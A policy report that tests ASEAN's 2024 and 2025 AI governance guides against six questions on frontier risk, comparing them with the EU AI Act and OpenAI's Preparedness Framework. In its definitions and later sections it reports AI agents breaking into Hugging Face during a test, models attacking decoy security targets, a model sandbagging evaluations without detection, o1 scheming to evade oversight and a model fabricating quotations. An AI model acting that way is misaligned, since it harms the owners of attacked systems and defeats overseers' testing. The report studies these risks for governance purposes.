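# Whether Southeast Asian regional AI guidance addresses frontier and catastrophic risk

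## What frontier risk is, and how to tell whether guidance addresses it

Frontier AI risk is the risk of serious harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It includes harmful use, loss of human control, and systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published guides on AI governance in 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 guide has a page on these risks. Southeast Asia imports frontier models and hosts data centres that can run them, so it is not obvious what a regional guide should recommend, or to whom.

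ASEAN is a political and economic union of eleven states: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and, since October 2025, Timor-Leste. The member states' digital ministers issue its AI guidance and endorsed the first guide in February 2024. The guidance is not binding. ASEAN describes adoption of the 2024 guide as "voluntary" and adds that the guide does not replace or supersede any law.

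### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Models that were at the frontier when ASEAN published its second guide in January 2025 no longer are.

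A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. Astra showed one in an expert-led test that OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into a working attack. Once the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped the sandbox (the sealed compartment in which a browser runs untrusted code) and ran commands on the computer itself. Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws before attackers do, so developers rarely want to remove it altogether.

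A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator must take a specified action. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is an example. Once a model reaches it, the company must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. OpenAI tested for it after an incident in July 2026, when agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and added decoy targets around them to see whether a model would attack the security infrastructure around a task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures,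 from tests run with production safeguards switched off, and they do not measure behaviour in ordinary use.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment can lead to it, but a misaligned system that its operators can still switch off remains under control. An example of loss of control would be a model that copies itself to other machines, resists shutdown and acquires the resources to keep running. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the ability to do this as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it. There are already smaller warning signs. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, which complicates any scheme that relies on testing.

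Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. The standard example is a new pathogen, designed with a model's help, that could kill millions. The threshold varies by document. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold is much lower in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, which includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

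ASEAN's 2025 guide uses "frontier risk" to refer to the "use, controllability, and value-alignment" of highly advanced generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code. These three terms correspond fairly well to dangerous capability, loss of control and misalignment. The guide uses "systemic risk" for effects such as lost jobs, weaker privacy and rising energy use. But in European law, as the European Commission explains it, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from the most advanced models, which is much closer to what ASEAN calls frontier risk.

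### Six questions

A text can name all of these dangers but contain no request for anyone to act on them. The following test is meant to identify such texts. It was made for this report and has no official standing.

1. Does the text name the hazards? A yes needs particular dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control. "Risks to society" is too vague.
2. Does it say which models it covers, by capability or by training compute? Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that went into training a model. Without some such line, a shop's chatbot and GPT-6 Astra fall under the same advice.
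3. Does it ask for pre-deployment evaluation, that is, testing for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release? Checks for accuracy or bias do not count, useful as they are.
4. Does it tie thresholds to actions, so that somebody must do something, or stop doing something, when a model reaches a stated level?
5. Does it send reports of serious incidents to a body that can act on them?
6. Does it give some body the access and expertise to check what developers claim?

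The first question is about what a text mentions, while the other five are about what it recommends or requires. Two current sets of rules provide examples of "yes" answers to those five.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It identifies these models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, as consolidated in July 2026). That is a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission's *General FAQ* uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

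Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model. A provider may contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities present no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run, are not exempt from these extra duties.

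*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu and in force since 2 August 2025, requires providers of such models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Providers must also reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A provider can show compliance by following a code of practice; otherwise it must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

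*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a cycle that a signatory runs at least once before putting a model on the market. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether the level is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

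The Code addresses thresholds, though it lets developers decide, at least in the first instance, where they lie. Signatories must define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when they expect a model to pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

The AI Office is the answer to the last two questions. The Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires signatories to give it their full, unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also submit a report on each model before putting it on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes, and the Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also has a separate section on supervision, investigation and enforcement for these providers. The test covers only whether the text provides for a body that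 can check, and not whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to use these reports and powers, which is harder to judge.

### OpenAI's thresholds

The second comparison is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules the company wrote for itself. Under it, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a system's ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds. At "High", the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. At "Critical", it also needs them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would meet that standard.

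The Critical level for cybersecurity is unusually concrete. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

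OpenAI applied the rule to its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating, the first for any model according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released Astra two days later and limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers.

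OpenAI had more evidence for the rating than a benchmark score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and while working through them Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported. A published threshold also helps people outside the company. On 4 September, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, relayed the rating in *Preparing for Impact* (2026) and told organisations to prepare for a change in AI-driven attacks.

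The Framework meets the criteria for hazards, pre-deployment evaluation and thresholds tied to actions, and it identifies models by capability. It is weaker on outside checks. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership may approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. Outside testers take part but do not make the decisions. When a Critical rating appeared possible, the company paused some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, which the company itself judged to be enough. OpenAI describes its procedure for reporting incidents to authorities in its document for regulators, where the duty to report comes mainly from law.

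A company can also rewrite its own rules. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the whole Framework, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November it required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Its two most senior executives then proposed common thresholds for the whole industry, under which each developer would show adequate safeguards before passing a threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal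 leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

### Whether the test is fair

A reader of the ASEAN guides may object that these criteria are too demanding. The guides are voluntary, and much of their advice is for organisations that use AI but will never train a frontier model. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool does not need a threshold for bioweapons, so the AI Act seems the wrong kind of standard for judging the guidance it uses.

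In the chapters that follow, a "no" describes what a text covers and is not a criticism of it. Good advice for a hospital might get five "no" answers. The test separates what a text mentions from what it asks for, because a page on biological weapons and runaway systems can easily be mistaken for a policy on them.

Voluntary status only partly excuses guidance that leaves out frontier risk, though. Signing the EU's Code is optional, even if the law behind it binds, and OpenAI's Framework began as one company's promise, yet both include thresholds. ASEAN's 2025 guide is also meant for more than users. ASEAN describes it as "a resource for ASEAN policymakers", and policymakers can ask for evaluations, set up a channel for incident reports or decide which body should receive them. Advice to users can also help address frontier risk. A guide that told a bank to ask its supplier for the results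 of dangerous-capability tests, and to buy elsewhere if there were none, would earn a partial yes on the third question without regulating any developer.

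## The 2024 guide, written for organisations that deploy AI

ASEAN's 2024 guide encourages organisations to question their suppliers. A bank that buys an AI system, for example, can use the contract to require its supplier to provide information. ASEAN suggests asking how the developer built and selected the model, what data it used, and what safeguards the model contains. These suggestions do not include asking for results from tests for dangerous capabilities. The guide explains in detail how an organisation should manage a system it has chosen to use, but contains very little about what the most capable systems could do.

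### Who and what it covers

Most of the guide's advice is for "deployers", which ASEAN defines as entities that use or implement an AI system, whether built in-house or by an outside company. The audience also includes developers, academics and anyone interested in using AI, and two chapters near the end are for policymakers. But the guide is for organisations "in the region", so a Californian company that sells its models in Southeast Asia is not clearly part of the intended audience.

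The main chapters cover "traditional AI", by which ASEAN means systems that recommend, filter or predict, such as a program that scores loan applications. Three pages near the end cover generative AI, the category that includes today's frontier models. The division is not strict, since one case study describes how Singapore's government approves its own products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A product team needs approval before anyone outside the team tests the product, and again before full release.

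The guide also covers only "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The phrase could mean that dual-use applications are covered or, if "non-" applies to both words, that they are excluded. ASEAN does not define the term or return to it. *From Paper to Practice* (2024), by Kristina Fong, an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, repeats the phrase once and later shortens it to "non-military and commercial uses", which suggests that she took dual-use applications to be outside the guide. A model that finds software flaws is a clear case of dual use, so on her apparent reading the guide would not apply to it. On the other reading, the guide would apply but would give no advice on military uses.

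### Seven principles and four components

The principle of transparency and explainability means that organisations disclose their use of AI and explain its decisions in terms people can follow. Fairness and equity means testing for bias against particular groups. Human-centricity rules out manipulative design and includes attention to jobs. Privacy and data governance covers personal data, while accountability and integrity makes deployers answerable for their systems' decisions. Robustness and reliability means that a system handles errors and unexpected input. The remaining principle, security and safety, is where a reader would expect to find frontier risk.

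The safety half of that principle is about harm from bad decisions. Deployers should assess risks before they put a system into use, reduce the known ones, and make sure a person can step in or the system can "safely disengage itself". ASEAN gives the example of a self-driving car that injures pedestrians. The security half is about attacks on AI systems, such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and model inversion (trying to recover that data from the finished model). A short list of considerations for security testing also includes zero-day attacks and disaster recovery. The guide discusses AI systems here only as targets, and does not mention that one could itself find and exploit a zero-day flaw, as Astra later did in testing.

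The guide puts its principles into practice through four components. Internal governance means clear roles, trained staff, a way to escalate riskier cases to senior staff and, where a company can afford one, an ethics board. Operations management follows a system through five stages, from defining the problem to monitoring the finished product. Stakeholder interaction covers disclosure to customers, training for employees, and ways for people to complain or have a human review a decision. The fourth component is a method for deciding how much control people should keep, the closest thing in the guide to a system of thresholds.

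### Choosing the level of human control

A deployer first states what the system should achieve, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions. It then estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Relevant factors include people's livelihoods, market integrity, privacy, and whether the damage is reversible. The guide provides no scale or formula, because ASEAN leaves the definition of harm and the calculation to each sector.

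The two estimates place the system on a four-square grid, which ASEAN sorts into three levels of risk. A minimal-risk system may run with little human intervention. A medium-risk system needs full or supervisory control, depending on its function and industry. People must control a high-risk system closely enough that it cannot make dangerous decisions on its own.

The level of risk then helps organisations choose between three arrangements. With a "human-in-the-loop", the system only recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor uses a program's prediction in making a diagnosis. With a "human-over-the-loop", the system acts while a person watches and can take over, like the driver of a partly automated car. With a "human-out-of-the-loop", the system acts alone and nobody can override it. ASEAN's example is a program that recommends products to shoppers.

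The grid is poorly suited to rare disasters. A catastrophic risk usually has a low probability and a very high severity. ASEAN's definition of high risk would include it, since the definition requires high severity "and/or" high probability. But ASEAN recommends a human in the loop for systems with both high severity and high probability, so a deployer could conclude that an unlikely catastrophe needs less human involvement. (The "and/or" also leaves no square of the grid for medium risk.) Because the grid has only two grades of severity, a wrong diagnosis and the failure of a national payment system can fall in the same square.

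ASEAN warns that reviewers who are used to accurate AI outputs may start clicking "approve" without looking. It also accepts that a human cannot approve every decision in high-speed trading.

### The template in Annex A

Annex A turns the guide into a form with 39 questions. ASEAN adapted the form from one that Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published in 2020. Developers, deployers and company ethics committees can use it. Most questions have suggested practices beside them, and each has a box for the answer.

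The form opens with four questions about purpose: whether the organisation has a clear reason to use AI, whether the benefits exceed the costs, and whether the project fits its values and its strategy. Four more cover governance, including who is responsible and whether senior management takes part. In the next part, on human control, the organisation estimates the probability and severity of harm, chooses a level of human involvement, plans how it will find new risks after deployment, and explains how staff could take over a safety-critical system.

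The section on operations is by far the longest, with 23 questions. Sixteen are about data and bias, and the rest cover topics such as explanation, robustness, monitoring and record-keeping. The form ends with four questions on communication, such as whether users can opt out.

The form is not scored, and no answer obliges the organisation to abandon a project. The organisation does not submit the form to anyone else, although ASEAN recommends keeping it for audits.

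### Generative AI, and what is missing

In the pages on generative AI, ASEAN lists six risks:

- mistakes and anthropomorphism, meaning errors that sound fluent and human, such as wrong medical answers or insecure software code;
- false or misleading information, whether a model produces it by accident or someone spreads it on purpose;
- impersonation and fraud, including deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images of real people);
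- breaches of copyright, either in the training data or in what a model produces;
- leaks of private or confidential information, since a model can reproduce its training data and employees can disclose secrets to it;
- biases that a model picks up from its training data and passes on.

ASEAN developed this list further in the 2025 guide. Phishing is the risk on the 2024 list closest to a dangerous capability, with a model helping a criminal write an email without the usual spelling mistakes. The 2024 guide suggests similarly modest remedies: a framework for sharing responsibility between developers and others, guidelines on developers' accountability, and digital watermarks for AI-generated content.

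A search of the guide's full text finds little of the vocabulary of frontier risk. The word "threshold" appears only in discussions of the severity of harm in healthcare, error alerts, and the performance of particular models. The guide does not mention weapons or biological or chemical threats. It treats autonomy as a normal property of AI systems and includes a prompt for project teams to list the actions that an "AI agent" will perform by itself, but it does not mention systems that copy themselves or acquire resources.

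The guide also doesn't cover loss of control, though it gives plenty of advice on keeping control, including human takeover, graceful shutdown and back-up systems. These measures suit a system that malfunctions but stops when someone switches it off, and are not much help with one that resists shutdown or hides what it can do.

In one sentence, ASEAN says that deployers should look for safety risks, "including the potential for accidental or malicious misuse", before they collect data or build a model. An organisation could reasonably take this as a reason to test what a malicious user could do with a model. But ASEAN does not explain how, and Annex A has no question on misuse.

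### A bank and an imported frontier model

Suppose that a bank in Manila buys access to an American frontier model that can find and exploit software flaws. The bank wants to search its own mobile app and payment system before criminals do. It fills in Annex A, and some of its answers might look like this:

| Question | The bank's answer | What this could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Purpose | Find flaws in the bank's own software, using test copies | Use of the model on other companies' systems |
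| 2.3 Roles | The security team runs the model, and a manager outside the team approves each project | Misuse by a single employee |
| 3.1 Probability and severity | Low probability, high severity: a test could stop payments, or a list of unrepaired flaws could leak | Treating the model as an ordinary office tool |
| 3.2 Human involvement | Human-in-the-loop: an engineer approves each attack before the model runs it | An accidental attack on the live payment system |
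| 3.4 Taking control | Staff can cut the model's network access and cancel its passwords | A faulty test that keeps running |
| 4.13 Representative training data | Unknown, since the developer has not disclosed the data | Nothing |
| 4.19 Robustness | Staff give the model misleading files and check that it keeps to its task | An outsider hijacking the model through a planted file |
| 4.21 Records | The bank logs every command | Misuse that nobody can trace |
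| 4.22 Reproduction by an independent team | Not possible without access to the developer's work | Nothing |

The form is useful for the bank's own conduct and covers the right subjects. An employee who wanted to use the model to rob customers would need a manager's approval, and the logs would help investigators afterwards. But the form cannot make the bank adopt these controls, and a careless bank could give vague answers throughout.

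Much of the danger arises before the bank signs a contract. The developer decides to train a model with these skills, judges whether its safeguards are strong enough, and chooses who can use its most powerful functions. Thieves might copy the model from the developer's servers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and no customer's risk assessment could have prevented it.

The bank depends on the developer even after deployment. Under question 3.3, the guide suggests tracking the system's performance and alerting staff when it gets worse. But a model may underperform on purpose, as Astra could in OpenAI's tests, and a bank is much less likely than OpenAI to notice.

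Criminals could also use a similar model to attack the bank. They would then be the deployers, and they would not complete Annex A. The bank would have to rely on its ordinary cybersecurity, for which the guide refers organisations to other standards.

In principle, the American developer could complete the form too. Question 3.1 would then cover harm to "users or developers and deployers". Only a suggestion to consider listing "all internal and external stakeholders" would cover strangers whose computers someone uses the model to attack. No question makes training or release depend on what the model can do.

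### Why the guide took another subject

While ASEAN was preparing the guide, other governments were discussing catastrophic risk. On 1 November 2023, countries at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, agreed to a declaration on AI safety, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore. The official wording is that they "agreed to" the declaration, though such countries are often described as signatories.

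In it, the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also raised "unintended issues of control". They said developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility", which includes safety testing and evaluations.

ASEAN seems to have finished its guide the following month, since the name of the file Fong cites appears to include the date 20 December 2023. Ministers endorsed the guide at their meeting in Singapore on 1 and 2 February.

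ASEAN, though, had settled on its subject long before Bletchley. The earlier ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025 had called for "best practice guidance on AI governance and ethics". Potkin and Wongcha-um report in *Southeast Asia to set ‘guardrails’ on AI with new governance code* that ministers agreed in February 2023 to develop a guide, and that Singapore led the talks. Singapore's communications ministry said the guide's purpose was to support "trusted deployment". Policymakers in the region were particularly concerned about misinformation. In August, Fong (2023) described it in *ASEAN’s New Dilemma* as a guide to the ethics and governance of AI applications. By October, Meta, IBM and Google had a draft for comment, according to Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*.

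Officials explained their approach mainly in terms of growth. Senior officials in three countries told Reuters that the EU had regulated too quickly, before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits. "We still want innovation," one of them said. The aims stated at the launch were consumer confidence and easier deployment across borders, according to PDPC's *Two Guides Unveiled at ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) 2024* (2024). The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* also attributes the light-touch approach to differences in digital readiness and institutional capacity among the member states. Only six had issued national AI policies by July 2024, according to ASEAN (2024).

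None of these statements mentions catastrophic risk, so they do not show that anyone deliberately left it out. Timing explains why the guide is about deployment. It explains less well why the guide lacks even a paragraph on frontier models, since Singapore led the drafting, had agreed to the declaration, and still had some weeks to propose one. However, all ten member states at the time developed the guide together, and seven of them were not on the Bletchley list.

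Fong thinks a light-touch guide suited the region because ASEAN has no central legislature and its members differ so much in capacity that "a more ambitious endeavour would miss the mark". She also acknowledges that voluntary advice may have no effect. The costs of following it fall hardest on small firms, and specialists are scarce. She cites an industry estimate that the Asia-Pacific region lacks 2.7 million cybersecurity professionals. The Manila bank would need such people to answer Annex A well.

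Her main criticism is that the guide is almost entirely preventive. She recommends more legal remedies for people whom AI has already harmed, and government support for red teaming, in which staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. She also proposes that a regional working group begin with the uses of AI that could harm societies most. That could have led ASEAN to consider frontier risk, although the harms she discusses are mostly cybercrime, misinformation, deepfakes and over-reliance on AI.

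### The six questions

On the six-question test for whether guidance addresses frontier risk, the 2024 guide gets six "no" answers, some of them closer than others.

| Question | Answer | Closest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the hazards? | No | Phishing, deepfakes and fraud |
| Does it say which models it covers, by capability or compute? | No | "Traditional AI", which is a type of system and not a level of capability |
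| Does it ask for pre-deployment evaluation? | No | Tests for robustness, bias and fitness for purpose, and the sentence on malicious misuse |
| Does it tie thresholds to actions? | No | More human control over riskier uses |
| Does it send incident reports to a body that can act? | No | Incident response plans, and reports to the organisation's own management |
| Does it give a body the means to check developers' claims? | No | Joint audits by deployers and developers, and a proposed regional working group |

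The answer on thresholds is the most debatable, because ASEAN does link levels of risk to actions, including human approval of every decision, which can be demanding. But it assigns risk levels to particular uses, so the same model might be minimal-risk in a shop and high-risk in a hospital. Reaching a given level of capability creates no requirements for the model's developer.

ASEAN proposed that the working group include representatives of every member state, develop tools, advise governments and keep up with new technology. It suggested guidelines for generative AI as a good first project. The group would have had no power to inspect a model or demand a developer's test results, though it could in time have become a body that checks developers' claims.

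## The 2025 guide and its page on frontier risk

ASEAN set up the working group it had proposed in 2024, and the group led the drafting of a guide to generative AI, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a web page of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Digital ministers launched the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* at their meeting on 16 and 17 January 2025, according to *Singapore*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

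The 2025 guide supplements the first one, whose definitions and advice continue to apply, but ASEAN wrote it for a different audience, policymakers. Its recommendations cover only what ASEAN could do as a region and exclude what national governments could do. ASEAN can convene a forum, write guidelines or agree on a vocabulary, but the guide does not recommend that a government pass a law or a developer run a test. Member states apply the recommendations voluntarily.

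Most of the guide's 52 pages deal with the six risks on the 2024 list. Section 2.2 covers frontier risk on a single page, page 17, under the heading "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration".

### What page 17 contains

ASEAN writes that policymakers should know about frontier risks so that they can respond to future progress in AI. It separates these risks from the six on the earlier list, which it describes as current problems with well-documented remedies.

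ASEAN divides frontier risk into use, controllability and misalignment. Under use, it describes people obtaining dangerous information from a model, including information about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, which might help them make biological weapons or carry out effective cyberattacks. Under controllability, it reports that experts disagree about when, or whether, AI could become fully autonomous and independent of human constraint. ASEAN gives misalignment one sentence, writing that in the longer term agentic systems (those that plan and act by themselves) might improve themselves, work without human oversight and pursue goals in ways that harm people.

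This was new, since the 2024 guide mentioned no weapons and assumed that a faulty system stops when someone switches it off. But page 17 also covers different kinds of problems. Scams, fraud and non-consensual deepfake pornography appear in the same paragraph as weapons, although deepfakes and fraud are already on ASEAN's list of present-day risks. Another paragraph, on jobs, privacy, and computing's use of energy and water, is longer than the sentence on misalignment. An official skimming the page could think that weapons and energy use are the same kind of problem.

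In the executive summary, ASEAN adds that the risks come from the "long-term evolution" of highly advanced models and are "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". The last phrase could describe either the risks or the models. The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (2025) took it to refer to the technology, which makes more sense. Neither reading gives a strong reason to wait, because one group with a model's help could release a pathogen, and a hacker can attack a bank in Manila from anywhere.

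The most important qualification is ASEAN's claim of a "broad consensus" that current technology cannot pose "such risks". The claim appears in the paragraph on controllability and applies only to loss of control, not to weapons or cyberattacks. But the heading "for Future Consideration" applies to the whole page, so ASEAN also postponed considering weapons and cyberattacks, without giving evidence that they could wait.

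### Where the wording came from

The "broad consensus" almost certainly comes from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report by 75 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Countries at the Bletchley summit had agreed to support the project. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore each had a member on its advisory panel, and Singapore's came from IMDA. ASEAN lists the interim report among its sources, and much of page 17 follows its executive summary almost word for word. At one point, ASEAN switches from its own term, "Gen AI", to the report's, "general-purpose AI".

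ASEAN also changed "systemic risks", the experts' term for effects on jobs, privacy and the environment, to "long-term systemic risks". Some experts believed that companies' current efforts to build autonomous AI could, if successful, lead to a loss of control. ASEAN left out the reference to current efforts and placed agentic systems in "the longer term".

Other changes made the page less reassuring than its source. The interim report found no strong evidence that the models of early 2024 could help people build biological weapons, and no substantial evidence that they could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. ASEAN left out both findings. The experts had also declined to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks because there was too little research, but ASEAN named all three and added explosives. Since some changes made the risks seem smaller and others made them seem larger, they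 look more like hasty condensing than a decision to play the risks down.

### The science in January 2025

The full version, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out the same month as the guide. ASEAN's drafters probably could not have used it, but it is the best available record of what scientists thought at the time. Its 96 contributors finished writing on 5 December 2024.

ASEAN's summary of the experts' views on loss of control was fair. The experts repeated the sentence about a broad consensus almost unchanged, and they did disagree about what might come next, as ASEAN said. But the summary left out how soon they thought the danger might arrive. Some considered loss of control implausible in the next several years, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. They could not rule it out if progress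 turned out to be extremely rapid, but thought it unlikely if progress was slower.

The abilities that might help an AI system undermine human control were already improving modestly. Before releasing o1, its newest model at the time, OpenAI ran or commissioned tests of ten of them, including deception and self-replication. An outside research organisation found that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning it could pursue a goal by evading oversight.

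The experts also described passive loss of control, which is missing from page 17. It happens when people hand important decisions to systems that are too fast or opaque to oversee, or trust a system so much that they stop checking it. The experts call it active loss of control when a system hides what it is doing or resists shutdown. ASEAN had already warned in 2024 about reviewers who click "approve" without looking. It could have presented that habit as an early form of passive loss of control that a bank or hospital can do something about.

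Placing misalignment in "the longer term" was only half right, because existing systems were often misaligned to some degree, according to the experts. In their example, researchers trained a model to summarise texts, using ratings from people who had little time to check its work. The ratings unintentionally rewarded summaries that were convincing but false, so the model produced more of them, including some with invented quotations that the raters believed were real.

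It was much less certain whether such faults could lead to a catastrophe. One argument is that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have an incentive to evade its overseers. The experts cited mathematical models that support this argument, but warned of significant limits to what anyone can infer from them.

The guide's introduction describes generative AI systems as "not creative, self-aware, or intelligent", but as tools that infer statistical trends from data and produce new content resembling it. This may be meant as a warning against anthropomorphism, one of the six risks. But it is little help in judging danger, because a working cyberattack does the same damage whether or not the model that wrote it counts as intelligent. The international experts consider only what a system does and produces when they define the abilities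 that could undermine control. They add that words such as "scheming" do not imply that a system is sentient or thinks like a human.

The evidence had changed more on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which ASEAN's consensus did not cover. In May 2024, the experts found that models could hack a highly insecure website but could not carry out attacks with many steps. By the end of the year, researchers had built systems that found and exploited some software flaws on their own. With human help, one system had discovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. It remained unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

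A model sometimes did better than experts with internet access at producing plans for biological weapons. In response, one company raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium". Carrying out such a plan still took substantial resources and expertise, and much of the relevant research was classified. Developers were already finding such abilities in their current models, so "long-term" was the wrong label for them, though none of this meant that a catastrophe was close.

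Even the full report was out of date when it appeared. After the experts finished writing, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 far outperformed earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note asking readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the experts made their assessments.

The consensus on loss of control lasted a little longer. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still quoted it, while noting growing evidence of abilities that could undermine control. Events in 2026 then made much of ASEAN's premise outdated.

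### From the hazards to the recommendations

ASEAN describes the frontier and systemic risks as "key considerations" behind several of its recommendations. Those recommendations appear in nine chapters: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, content provenance (ways to tell where a text or image came from), safety research, and AI for public good. The table shows how those chapters address each hazard from page 17.

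| Hazard on page 17 | Where it reappears | What ASEAN suggests there |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Nowhere | Nothing |
| Cyberattacks | Security (3.6c) | Guidelines on secure design that consider AI-written phishing and code |
| Loss of control | Safety research (3.8), though not by name | Sharing research and setting regional priorities |
| Misalignment | Safety research (3.8), as "alignment" | The same |
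| Scams and deepfakes | Content provenance (3.7) and public good (3.9b) | Sharing ways to label AI content, and teaching people to spot it |
| Job losses | Public good (3.9b) | Training for workers |
| Privacy | Data (3.2b) | A common approach to personal data |
| Energy and water use | Safety research (3.8), in a phrase | Research that includes environmental effects |

Weapons are the first hazard on page 17 and the only one the guide doesn't mention again. Some of its general advice might still help. ASEAN proposes regional guidelines on safety practices for developers and deployers (3.3a), such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs. A filter can block a request for help with a pathogen, but an official who drafted the guidelines from that recommendation alone would have no reason to think of pathogens.

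The guide covers cyber risk better. Only recommendation 3.6c contains the phrase "frontier risks", but its examples are phishing and AI-written code, and it aims to help organisations secure their own AI systems. The other two recommendations on security do not mention frontier risk but would probably do more to reduce it. ASEAN suggests sharing experience with bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and making it easier to report flaws across the public and private sectors (3.6a). Repairing the reported flaws would leave fewer for attackers to exploit with AI models. ASEAN also wants cybersecurity authorities, AI safety institutes, companies and universities to exchange information regularly about attackers' methods (3.6b).

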